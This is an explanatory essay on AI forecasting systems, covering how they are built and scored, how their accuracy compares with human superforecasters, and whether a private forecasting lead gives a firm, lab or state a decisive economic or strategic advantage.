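# Private and Public AI Forecasting: Who Gains When Some Can Foresee More Than Others

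## What can AI forecasters do, and who has the best ones?

An AI forecaster is a system built on language models that researches a question about the future and returns a probability, such as 30%. The question might be whether a party will win an election, whether two countries will be at war by December or whether a share price will pass some level. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began testing human forecasters in the 1980s by collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts. The economist Tim Harford (2026) writes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that these experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later found a small group of people whose forecasts were consistently more accurate than nearly everyone else's, and called them superforecasters.

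The best AI forecasters now do about as well as these people, and some of the strongest may not be open to everyone. This raises two questions that few writers have considered together. The first is whether a laboratory, firm or state with a better forecaster than its rivals gains a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large and lasting enough to prevail over all of them, or only an ordinary edge. The second is whether machine forecasts should be a public good, as weather forecasts largely are. One person can use a public good without leaving less for others, and it is hard to exclude anyone from using it. The literature on both questions is thin, so much of the reasoning relies on analogies with markets, espionage and meteorology, though the abilities of AI forecasters are better documented.

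### Scoring a probability

No single outcome can refute a forecast of 30%, since events with a 30% chance often happen. Researchers therefore score forecasters over many questions, usually with the Brier score. For each question, they take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square it, then average the squares. Lower scores are better. An infallible forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Calibration is a narrower measure of how well stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives many events an 80% chance, about 80% of them happen.

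Suppose Ana answers ten questions, saying 80% to five of them and 20% to the other five. Four of the first group happen and one of the second, so her calibration is perfect. She is off by 0.2 on eight questions and by 0.8 on two, so her Brier score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.16. Ben knows exactly what Ana knows but overstates his confidence, saying 100% and 0% instead. He is exactly right eight times and completely wrong twice, for a worse score of 0.20. Carla also knows what Ana knows but understates her confidence, saying 60% and 40%, and she gets 0.20 as well. Dan says 50% every time. He is perfectly calibrated because five of the ten events happened, but he scores 0.25 because his forecasts don't distinguish the events that happened from those that didn't.

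On these questions, a forecaster who knows what Ana knows scores 0.16 plus the square of the difference between their forecast and Ana's. Stating a higher or lower number than Ana's makes the score worse, which is why statisticians call the Brier score a proper scoring rule. Language models tend to behave like Carla.

### How an AI forecaster works

A language model on its own has no information about events after its training data end, and forecasting next month's events depends mostly on recent news. Developers therefore wrap the model in a scaffold, a program that directs its searches and sub-questions and averages its answers. Metaculus, a website where people compete at forecasting, runs dozens of simple scaffolds as a benchmark. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes how they work. The program searches the internet, puts a summary of the news into a prompt of about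 thirty lines, and asks the model to write down how much time is left, what happens if nothing changes, one scenario that leads to No and one that leads to Yes. The model then gives a probability. It does this five times, and the program submits a combination of the five probabilities.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage of a more elaborate system, from the hedge fund Bridgewater, in unusual detail. Several agents, each a language model working alone, get the same question. Each agent searches for information and uses what it finds to choose its next search, until it is ready to give a forecast. Cassi, a company whose system leads the best-known ranking, begins with a more orderly search. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the program first generates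 sub-questions and search queries, then filters the results for relevance and freshness before a group of models makes forecasts.

The way a model searches affects its accuracy. On one set of questions, the Bridgewater team's Brier score improved from 0.123 with no search to 0.117 when the model wrote three queries at the start and received the results in a batch, and to 0.114 when it could decide what to search for as it went. These differences matter because the gap between superforecasters and the general public was only 0.034 on a closely comparable set.

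A single run is unreliable because the agent can miss the one article that matters, use the wrong base rate (how often such things have happened before), or give a wild answer by chance. Averaging many runs removes much of this error, and it proved surprisingly hard to beat. When Alur and colleagues had another model read all the forecasts and choose its own number, accuracy fell because the model gave outliers too much weight. Giving a supervising model a narrower job worked better. It finds the points on which the agents disagree, runs new searches to settle them, and then produces a combined forecast.

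The last step corrects forecasts that are too close to 50%. A language model may give a forecast of 60% when the evidence supports 85%, probably as a by-product of training on human ratings. The usual correction, Platt scaling, moves forecasts away from 50%. In its simplest form, it raises the odds to a fixed power, which the developer fits to past questions. With a power of 2, a forecast of 60% (odds of 3 to 2) becomes 69% (9 to 4), 40% becomes 31%, and 50% stays the same.

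In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander described asking a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system gave a probability of 7% and cited 212 sources. This took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters would have needed weeks and tens of thousands of dollars to produce something similar. A system from a rival company, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2040.

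### How accurate they are

The evidence suggests parity, at least on questions that have a clear answer and resolve soon. Each of the comparisons behind this conclusion is flawed, though in different ways.

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the only ongoing benchmark that ranks machines against superforecasters. Some of its questions come automatically from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The rest come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. In July 2026 Cassi's system was the best AI entry, and the institute could not distinguish it statistically from the superforecasters (p = 0.41). If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a shortfall at least as big as Cassi's about 41% of the time. Entries from xAI (p = 0.16 and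 0.15) and Google DeepMind (p = 0.14) were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, though the evidence of a shortfall was stronger. On the market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first machine to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. On the benchmark's index, always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford reports scores of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best AI forecasters, 62.8 for ordinary people, and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning.

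The human forecasts are the weak part of this comparison, because the superforecasters made them in 2024 and today's AI systems answer newer, different questions. The Institute adjusts statistically for the difficulty of the questions, but it concedes that the adjustment grows less reliable with time. Warren Hatch objects strongly to the comparison in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. Hatch has a stake in the matter, since his company, Good Judgment, sells the work of human superforecasters, but the objection is sound because the newer systems and the superforecasters have answered none of the same questions. The Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. According to Harford's October column, the human forecasts were still being collected, and no result seems to have come out since.

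The Bridgewater team tested its system on the superforecasters' own questions from 2024, and it scored 0.108 to their 0.111. But the team ran the test afterwards, when many of the answers were already on the internet, so it had to keep the search engine from finding them. The team estimates that about 1.65% of search results still revealed information about the answers.

A system that sees the market price can score respectably by copying it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* cites an older model, GPT-4.5, whose forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market's. *The Copier Line*, a critique of ForecastBench, found that 442 of 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the market price they were given, and none demonstrably beat it. The best systems may still add something of their own. On 76 market questions, Bridgewater's system scored 0.075 with the price in view, while the price alone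 scored 0.096 (lower is better). On a harder set of 1,610 questions, the market scored 0.111 and the system 0.126, but a blend of the two beat either one. These results don't show whether anyone can turn such a contribution into lasting profit.

Metaculus runs the cleaner experiment. In its FutureEval tournaments professional forecasters and bots answer the same questions at about the same time. The organisers pick the ten best bots by their results on questions the professionals never see, which guards against rewarding luck. In the spring 2026 round the professionals had three days for each question and could talk to one another; the bots had the last hour and a half and could not see the humans' forecasts. For a yes-or-no question that resolves Yes, the bots' score is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability). A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the true outcome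 18% less probability than the professionals did, in relative terms, and a score of −0.26 that they gave it about a quarter of one per cent less. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the seasons so far:

| Season | Average score of the ten best bots against ten professionals | Professionals significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
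| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, so it provides almost no evidence of a gap. Individual professionals still look a little stronger than the bots. Four of the ten outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Metaculus's professionals are not Good Judgment's superforecasters, as Hatch stresses, so parity with the professionals doesn't establish parity with the superforecasters.

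In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions, people and bots compete in one table. Preseen's bot came third in spring 2026. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. By 20 August the bot laertes was leading with 661 points to the best human's 621, and bots held five of the top ten places, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* by Robert de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen. Those standings are from a contest still under way, and luck plays a large part over fifty questions. A high rank can also overstate a bot's skill, because many entrants answer only some of the questions. One of Metaculus's plain bots finished 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup, but it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a digest of Metaculus's analyses.

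### Who can use which system

Much of this ability is for sale. The start-ups FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer forecasts, and Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude trail the specialised systems by only some months. Some forecasts are free, and Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) lists the three companies' probabilities and reasoning alongside human experts' probabilities. Among the leading forecasters that outsiders can see, barriers to entry are low. Hobbyists built seven of the top ten bots in the spring FutureEval tournament, and the bot that came eleventh is open-source.

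The public can see little more than a score for other systems. Torchcast, a company whose three entries led ForecastBench's preliminary table in July, describes its design as proprietary and uses both commercial models and models it trained itself. Another entry, which ranks above the superforecasters on market questions, is anonymous, so an outsider who wanted to buy a forecast would not know whom to ask. Even less is public about systems in closed trials, where a developer lets a few chosen customers use a system before general sale, so it is hard to say how many there are.

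Investment firms have their own reasons to keep their work private. Bridgewater shared much of its method, but its forecaster searches an internal news archive, among other sources. A fund with a better system would have less reason to publish anything.

The AI laboratories xAI and Google DeepMind have both entered ForecastBench, so they are clearly interested in forecasting. A laboratory can also use an unreleased model to make forecasts privately, and outsiders would not learn how well it did, because a benchmark can rank only what someone enters. The best forecaster in existence is therefore at least as good as the top one in the public rankings, and may be better by an unknown amount.

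### Four kinds of inequality

A forecasting lead is the gap in accuracy, speed or coverage between one actor's forecasts and the best that others can get. It can come from a better model, more computing power to run it, or data that others lack. How much an actor gains from a lead depends on its ability to act on the forecasts. In practice, an actor can have some of these four advantages without the others, and a policy that equalizes one may not change the rest.

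When Metaculus surveyed the makers of its spring bots, each of the ten best-placed outside respondents was using GPT-5.2 or a later model in that series. The same few models are open to all, and after the autumn 2025 tournament Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* found that choices about the scaffold mattered much more than the choice of model. Inequality in models and scaffolds stays modest as long as the laboratories sell their best models, but it could grow quickly if they stopped. Everyone else would then have only open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. In a discouraging analogy from mathematics, the best closed system solved nine of ten research problems in a test by First Proof (2026), while the open-weight entrant solved none. The gap was smaller in forecasting itself. Among Metaculus's 65 plain bots in the spring, one running the open-weight DeepSeek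 3.2 came fifth, averaging 7.2 points to the leader's 11.3, with overlapping margins of error.

Even people who use the same model can get different results if they differ in inference compute, the computing power used to run a model rather than train it. Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots that differed only in how long the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned longer won in every pair. In the highest-ranked pair, the scores were 11.3 and 4.6. If reasoning time made no difference, the chance of this result would be 1 in 256, though the pairs all faced the same questions and so are not quite independent. In mathematics, the last few problems are expensive to solve. First Proof's winning system spent $1,888 to solve nine problems, while a plain query to the underlying model solved seven for $36. In forecasting, more compute also lets people cover more questions. At $8 a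 forecast, asking a thousand questions afresh every day costs about $2.9 million a year, which a large fund or a foreign ministry could easily afford but most newspapers and charities could not.

The data on the open web seems to serve everyone about equally well. Metaculus gave one model eleven different search set-ups and found no clear winner. A real gap would have to come from material that no search service carries, such as a bank's record of its clients' orders or a government's intercepted cables. Nobody has publicly measured how much such material would help an AI forecaster. In Bridgewater's experiment with market prices, the agents had already searched the web freely, and showing them the price still cut their Brier score from 0.085 to 0.075, about 12%. A price sums up what other people know, so if it helps that much after a thorough search, secret information might also help on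 the questions it bears on.

Finally, people differ in what they can do with a forecast. If there is an 80% chance that a strait will close to shipping next month, an insurer can raise its premiums and a navy can move its ships, but a poor country that imports its grain can do little unless it has the cash to buy early. Acting well also takes conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if someone takes a particular action. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on these about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. People must also be willing to take a forecast seriously. Alexander once asked two AI forecasters about the chances of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause into which his own movement was putting a lot of money and energy. They answered 1% and 2.2%. He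 decided that such systems aren't good at this kind of question, and did not give up on the treaty. He may well have been right, but a minister with the best forecaster in the world could dismiss an unwelcome forecast for the same reason.

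## What is a better forecast worth to the person who holds it?

A forecast is worth something to its holder only if it can change what they do. Suppose a firm sends one ship a month through a strait that closes in one month out of ten. Sending the ship into a closure costs the firm $100,000, and a detour costs an extra $20,000. If the firm knows only how often the strait closes, it should always use the strait. That costs $10,000 a month on average, against $20,000 for always taking the detour.

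Now the firm gets a calibrated AI forecaster, which puts the chance of closure at 40% in one month out of five and at 2.5% in the others. The detour is worth taking when the chance of closure exceeds 20%, which is the cost of the detour divided by the loss it prevents. So the firm takes the detour in the 40% months and uses the strait in the rest, at an average cost of $6,000 a month (0.2 × 20,000 + 0.8 × 2,500). The forecaster saves it $4,000 a month. Perfect foresight would save $8,000, because the firm would pay for a detour only when the strait was going to close.

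The forecast cannot make the firm worse off on average, since the firm can always ignore it. David Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) generalised this idea. In Blackwell's sense, one source of information is more informative than another if adding noise to the first reproduces the second. As Kosenko (2021) restates the result, everyone who maximises expected utility (the average value of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) then prefers the more informative source, whatever their goals and options.

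A better forecast may still be worth nothing to the person who holds it. A second firm, whose detour costs $50,000, would need a 50% chance of closure before it changed course, so it uses the strait every month and gains nothing from the forecaster. A third firm, whose detour costs $2,000, takes it even in months when the forecast chance of closure is only 2.5%, so it gains nothing either. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, found the same effect in five-day yes-or-no rain forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Users whose cost of protection was about 0.3 of the loss it prevented got up to 40% of the value of perfect forecasts, while users with a ratio above 0.6 or below 0.2 got none. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, because each could choose their own threshold for acting.

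This complicates using Brier scores to judge who has the better forecaster. Richardson notes that the Brier score, measured against a forecast of the long-run average, equals the value of the forecasts averaged over users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real users' ratios are not spread evenly. The few studies Richardson cites found 0.02 to 0.05 for orchard owners and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. So a forecaster can improve its Brier score while becoming less useful to a particular user. When a language model gives two probabilities for the same event in reply to differently framed requests, averaging them can't worsen the expected Brier score compared with picking one at random. But in *Probability Contracts* (2026), averaging still led to costlier decisions in 3 of 20 combinations of model and cost. Raeth and Ludwig (2025), in *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill*,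 compared a conventional weather model with a machine-learning one on simulated decisions about frost, heat and wind power, and found that which model was better could change even between decisions that looked alike.

Blackwell's result also assumes that people know how their information relates to the world. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) point out in *Value of Partial Information* that people often know this only in part. Suppose the shipping firm's forecaster is a fraud, and the chance of closure is 10% every month whatever it predicts. If the firm trusts it, the firm pays for a detour in one month out of five, and its average cost rises from $10,000 to $12,000. A forecaster with no track record could do this kind of harm, and so could one that predicts elections well but strait closures badly.

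### Betting on an edge

Markets are the simplest way to turn a better forecast into power over resources. Suppose a contract costs $0.50 and pays $1 if an event happens. Someone whose calibrated probability for the event is 0.55 or 0.65 should buy, but how much should they buy in each case?

John Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, answered this question with the example of a gambler who gets early but imperfect news of baseball results over a private wire. Staking everything on each bet maximises the gambler's average winnings. With a 65% chance of winning each even-money bet, a hundred such bets multiply the stake by about 250 billion on average. But all of that average comes from the one case in about five quintillion in which the gambler wins every bet, because a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing.

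Kelly instead had the gambler stake a fixed fraction *f* of their capital on each bet. A win multiplies the capital by 1 + *f* and a loss by 1 − *f*, so if the chance of winning is *p*, the expected growth in the logarithm of the capital is

*p* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest when *f* = 2*p* − 1. For a contract at any price *c* below *p*, the equivalent stake is (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). The table gives results at a price of $0.50, assuming the bets are independent and never move the price.

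| | Belief 0.55 | Belief 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of capital to stake | 10% | 30% |
| Expected log growth per bet | 0.5% | 4.6% |
| Typical multiple of the starting capital after 100 bets | 1.65 | 97 |
| Chance of being ahead after 100 bets | about 69% | about 94% |

The second gambler's edge over the market price is three times the first's (0.15 against 0.05), but their capital grows nine times as fast. The growth rate is roughly twice the square of the edge, because a larger edge earns more on each dollar and also justifies betting more dollars. Each gambler's expected Brier score is better than the market price's by the square of their edge, which is 0.0025 for the first gambler and 0.0225 for the second. The second gambler's improvement is about two-thirds of the gap in Brier score between superforecasters and the general public.

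All this assumes that the gambler's belief is right. If the gambler believes 0.65 and the true chance is 0.55, staking 30% shrinks the capital by about 1.6% a bet, and a hundred bets typically lose four-fifths of it. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) shows that being more accurate than the market is neither necessary nor sufficient for profit. Suppose the true chance is 0.6, the price is 0.5 and the forecast is 0.9. The forecast is less accurate than the price, but someone who buys because of it still makes ten cents per contract on average, because the true chance is also above the price. With three possible outcomes, the reverse can happen. In one of the paper's examples, the forecast has a better expected Brier score than the market, but a gambler who follows Kelly's rule loses 28 cents of every dollar on average.

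Gu and colleagues prove that another rule is safer. In its Brier version, a forecaster who says *p* when the price is *q* buys a number of contracts proportional to *p* − *q*. If the true chance is *t*, then holding 2(*p* − *q*) contracts earns on average

2(*p* − *q*)(*t* − *q*) = [(*t* − *q*)² − (*t* − *p*)²] + (*p* − *q*)²,

minus whatever the forecaster loses by pushing up the price as they buy. The square brackets hold the forecast's advantage in accuracy over the price, and the last term is never negative. A forecaster who is more accurate than the market therefore makes money on average, provided the market is liquid, meaning that it can absorb the purchase without much change in price. In the odd case above, the bracket is −0.08 and the last term 0.16, which explains how an inaccurate forecaster can still profit.

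### Private gain and public use

The gambler's winnings are other people's losses. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1971) built a theory on this in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, which separates foreknowledge from discovery. Foreknowledge is early news of something that everyone will learn in time, such as next year's weather. Discovery finds something that might otherwise stay hidden forever, such as an alloy that makes cheap fusion power possible. Forecasts of elections, wars and prices are mostly foreknowledge. Conditional forecasts seem closer to discovery, because nobody ever learns for certain what would have happened if a different action had been taken.

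In Hirshleifer's main example, each person will harvest 200 units of corn next year if conditions are good and 80 if they are bad. People can trade claims to that corn in advance. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of corn today, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5. One person secretly learns that the year will be good. They sell their 80 bad-year claims, which they alone know to be worthless, for 40 units and use the proceeds to buy 133 more good-year claims. They end up with 333 units, and everyone else together has 133 fewer. The total harvest does not change. If the whole community had learned the news together, prices would have changed but nobody would have ended up with more corn, so the community should pay nothing for the news.

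A private forecast may not even lead its holder to put their own land to better use. In Hirshleifer's example, everyone can invest one unit of today's corn in one of two crops, which yield 25 extra units only in a good year or 24 only in a bad one. Before the news is public, the good-year crop is worth 7.5 units today and the bad-year crop 12, so everyone plants for a bad year. Even someone who knows that a good year is coming does so, because they can sell the bad-year crop in advance for 12. Prices change only when the news becomes public, and then everyone plants for a good year. The informed person has some reason to publish the news, since the price of good-year claims then jumps from 0.3 to 0.5, but only after buying as many claims as possible.

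Public foreknowledge is useful when people can still change what they produce, but it may do harm when they can't. Suppose two farmers, Eva and Finn, know that one of them will harvest 100 sacks and the other nothing, with equal chances. Beforehand, they can agree to pool their harvests and take 50 sacks each. If a perfect forecast comes out before they sign, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, and the insurance disappears. How much this hurts them depends on how much they dislike risk. If a farmer's satisfaction rises with the square root of the harvest, an even chance of 100 sacks or nothing is worth the same as a guaranteed 25, so each would give up as many as 25 of their 50 sacks to keep the forecast from coming out before they sign. Hirshleifer concluded more generally that a community of cautious people who have not yet traded would pay an outsider not to reveal what will happen.

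The harm goes away if the farmers sign the pooling agreement before hearing the forecast. It also goes away if the warning would let the unlucky farmer save more than about 17 sacks by planting something else, because both farmers would then prefer the early forecast even without pooling. They would still do best to sign first, since they could then share the saved sacks as well.

### When others know who is better informed

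If only Eva has the forecast and Finn doesn't know she has it, she pools when she will harvest nothing and refuses when she will harvest 100. She ends up with either 50 or 100 sacks, 75 on average, and Finn gets 50 or nothing. If Finn knows she has the forecast, he should realise that she will offer to pool only when the harvest is his, and he should refuse. Then Eva gets 100 or nothing, which is worse for her than the certain 50 she could have had if neither had the forecast. She might even pay to get rid of the forecaster, or to prove that she hadn't looked at the forecast yet.

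In this case, suspicion prevents a deal that would have benefited both sides. When people trade only to win a bet, suspicion can end trade altogether. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives roughly this example. Gita will win $1 from Hal if a share price rises and pay him $1 if it falls. A hidden clue, numbered 1 to 5, bears on which will happen. Clues 1 and 4 make a rise likely, 2 and 5 make a fall likely, and 3 leaves the chances even. Gita can tell only which of three groups the clue is in: {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Hal can also tell only the group, but his groups are {1}, {2, 3} and {4, 5}.

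Suppose the clue is 3. Gita sees "3 or 4" and puts the chance of a rise at two-thirds. Hal sees "2 or 3" and puts the chance of a fall at two-thirds. If they are naive, they both take the bet. But suppose Gita considers what Hal's agreement would mean. Hal can recognise clue 1 and would refuse the bet, so if Gita sees "1 or 2" and Hal accepts, the clue must be 2, which is bad for her. She should therefore refuse whenever she sees "1 or 2". By the same reasoning, Hal should refuse whenever he sees "4 or 5". That means both could accept only when the clue is 3, and then the bet is an even gamble, which anyone slightly averse to risk will turn down.

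Milgrom and Stokey prove that, under three conditions, private information never gives traders a reason to trade, so the holder of the better forecast earns nothing from it. The traders must start from a position that no trade could improve for everyone, they must agree on how to interpret news, and it must be common knowledge that any deal suits everyone who accepts it. (Common knowledge means that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.) Hirshleifer had assumed that one informed person could trade at roughly unchanged prices. Milgrom and Stokey answer that any attempt to do so would move the price to reflect the information before the trader could profit.

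That is hard to believe of real markets, and the theorem depends on very strong assumptions. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) objects that the theorem assumes every trader can calculate the equilibrium price, and so leaves out how prices form. Many people also trade for reasons other than winning a bet. A farmer sells wheat in advance to be sure of an income, and a pension fund sells shares to pay pensions. Someone with a better forecast can profit by hiding among them. The theorem is better read as describing a limit that a market approaches as more traders know or suspect that the person on the other side is better informed.

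Even people who want to cooperate can lose by knowing more. *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes a game in which two players decide whether to invest in a project. One knows exactly how good the project is, and the other gets only a crude signal, good or bad. When the project is very good or very bad, they make the same choice and earn the same. For a project in between, each earns, say, 0.8 if both invest, and a player who invests alone loses 0.2. The crude signal is then no better than a coin toss, and the poorly informed player follows it. The informed player does best to invest anyway, for an average of 0.3 (half of 0.8 minus half of 0.2). The other player averages 0.4, because they never invest alone. The informed player earns less because they can't tell what their partner will do. A forecaster that could also predict the partner's choice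 would close the gap.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, argues that the classic examples in which a player loses by learning more compare two different games, one with the extra information and one without it. Within a single larger game, a player whose information improves while nothing else changes can't end up worse off. This fits the farmers example, where Eva gains from her forecast while Finn is unaware of it, but she loses once he finds out. A better forecaster is therefore worth most to someone who can keep it secret, and a laboratory that tops a public ranking has given up part of that value in exchange for publicity.

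### When an edge becomes decisive

The betting arithmetic suggests that an ordinary edge must be large, usable, repeatable and hard for others to counter before it becomes a decisive advantage, though no theorem establishes the point at which that happens.

The size of a gambler's edge matters a great deal because the growth of their capital depends on the square of that edge. At even odds, a gambler with an edge of 15 percentage points doubles their capital in about 15 bets. With an edge of 5 points it takes about 140 bets, and with an edge of 1 point about 3,500. Repetition can make up for a small edge, but only if there are thousands of separate chances to use it.

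An edge is usable if its holder can act on it at a scale that matters. The shipping firm with the expensive detour could not use its forecaster at all. Hirshleifer points out that a person with valuable foreknowledge may have little money to stake and may struggle to sell the forecast, since anyone can claim to have one. There may also be no market in the event itself. Eli Whitney, who invented the cotton gin, could have bet on cheaper cotton, but many other things affected the price. Limits on the stake can also keep winnings from compounding. Kelly imagines a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week and not reinvest his winnings. With a 65% chance of winning each bet, he makes about $30 in a hundred weeks, and his winnings grow only in proportion to his edge.

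The bets must also be independent. A hundred positions that all depend on whether one central bank raises interest rates amount to a single bet, and a gambler with a 65% chance of winning it has a 35% chance of losing it. A state deciding whether to go to war faces much the same problem, because it can't count on fighting enough wars for good and bad luck to average out.

Finally, rivals must be unable to respond. They can buy a similar forecaster, copy what the holder does or refuse to deal. In a market, price changes can also reduce the holder's advantage. Suppose that by the time our gambler buys at a belief of 0.65, other people's trades or the gambler's own have pushed the price from $0.50 to $0.60. The growth rate falls from 4.6% a bet to 0.5%, and a hundred bets at the new price typically multiply the capital by 1.7 instead of 97. Winning also makes it harder to find people to bet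 against. A gambler who has turned $10 million into $970 million needs people to take the other side of a bet of about $290 million at the old odds, after they have watched the gambler win about 65 of the last hundred bets.

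## How much better could forecasts become?

A gambler's capital grows much faster with a larger edge, so whether a forecasting lead could become decisive depends partly on how much today's best forecasts can be improved.

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic when it comes from ignorance, which better data or clearer thinking can remove. They call it aleatoric when it would remain however skilled the forecaster was, because the outcome depends on things nobody can know yet. In the earlier example, Dan's Brier score was worse than Ana's because he didn't know what she knew, but it is harder to tell which kind of uncertainty explains Ana's own score of 0.16. Suppose she gives a bill an 80% chance of passing, and her only doubt is how one senator will vote. If the senator has already decided and told her staff, someone with better sources could move much closer to 0% or 100%. If the senator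 will make up her mind during next week's debate, perhaps nobody could move that close yet.

If an event has a chance *t* given everything that anyone could know today, the best possible expected Brier score for it is *t*(1 − *t*). That is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.16 for an 80% chance and about 0.01 for a 99% chance. Nobody can observe *t* directly, so people can disagree about how much the same scores could improve.

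### The case for a low ceiling

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think forecasts have very little room to improve. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they argue that machines far outplay people at chess because chess rewards fast calculation, which few real-world tasks do. They expect forecasting to have a high "irreducible error" and think people are already close to it. They therefore predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They concede that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration.

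The prediction had no deadline, but Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, took it to cover at least a decade. They bet against it, giving a 60% chance that AI would meaningfully outperform most trained people by the end of November 2026. One result that would meet their standard is a win over superforecasters working without AI, but there hasn't clearly been one. The Forecasting Research Institute judged in July that its results fitted parity better than outperformance, and Wilson found no significant gap between bots and professionals in the summer. Ren and Khoja would also accept a better Brier score than a respected platform such as Metaculus or Polymarket on a representative set of questions. Whether AI has achieved that is more arguable. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an AI has won the seasonal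 Metaculus Cup for the first time, but one win in so short a contest could easily be luck.

AI matching human forecasters wouldn't show how much better forecasts could become, because AI should reach that level whether it then stops, with people already near the limit, or keeps improving because they are far from it. Alexander thought about the prediction for a long time without finding a decisive refutation. In July, he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive one within two. The bots gained only about one point on the professionals between spring and summer (p = 0.784), which is consistent with either a plateau or slow improvement.

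Another difficulty, which de Neufville notes, is that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. If the people in these contests improve along with the bots, the two could stay tied even as both get much better. Narayanan and Kapoor restated their broader thesis in September 2025, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, but they don't seem to have revised their prediction about forecasting since the bots drew level.

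### Football, baseball and films

An older study, *Prediction Without Markets* (Goel, Reeves and colleagues, 2010), gives some support to the idea of a low ceiling. It measured how much better prediction markets were than very simple methods. For American football, the simple model started from the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and added half the difference between the two teams' winning rates over their last 16 games. If the home team had won 12 of its 16 and the visitors 8, the model gave the home team a 70.5% chance.

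Las Vegas bookmakers' forecasts of the winning margin had a typical error of 13.3 points, and the model's was only 0.4 points, or 3%, larger. (Typical error here means the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error.) In baseball, the market and a similar model were about equally accurate over nearly 20,000 games. For the opening weekends of 97 films, a model that used only the numbers of screens and web searches had a typical error 6% larger than a popular play-money market's.

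The team concluded that a few facts captured nearly all the predictive power available. But two methods can also perform alike because both miss the same things. The researchers checked for this in the football market by adding the teams' identities to the market's forecast, which didn't improve it. That rules out one kind of mistake, though a far better forecaster might find others. The team also accepted that small differences in accuracy can add up for someone who bets constantly. It doubted their value in politics, policy and business, where decisions are rarer and a forecast is only one of many sources of error.

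Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, still expects AI to become at most slightly superhuman at predicting most of the events people care about. In July 2026 he argued in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that these events are as chaotic as next month's weather. He disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what this would imply for AI in general. He thinks AI will eventually far surpass people at most things, and that forecasting is a poor test because it resembles Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He limits his claim about forecasting to the next couple of years and does not extend it to a true superintelligence.

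### Alexander's estimate

In August, Scott Alexander replied to Reeves in *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He pointed out that sports leagues work hard to keep results uncertain. They cap salaries and help weak teams recruit, because nobody would watch a sport in which the tallest player always won. Even the best team might have only a 90% chance of beating the worst, whereas some geopolitical questions deserve a probability of 99% or more.

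The scores support this objection. Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, and lower scores are better. The football markets improved on that by about 0.04, while the professionals on Metaculus, where most of the questions are geopolitical, improve on it by 0.13. Goel and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams, where the market still had only a small advantage. Alexander was unconvinced, since the gap between the two sets of scores suggests that sport is harder to predict. But the larger improvement on Metaculus doesn't show that anyone could forecast better than the professionals. Some of it must come from easy questions that a simple rule would also get right. The professionals still have a score of about 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that is due to chance.

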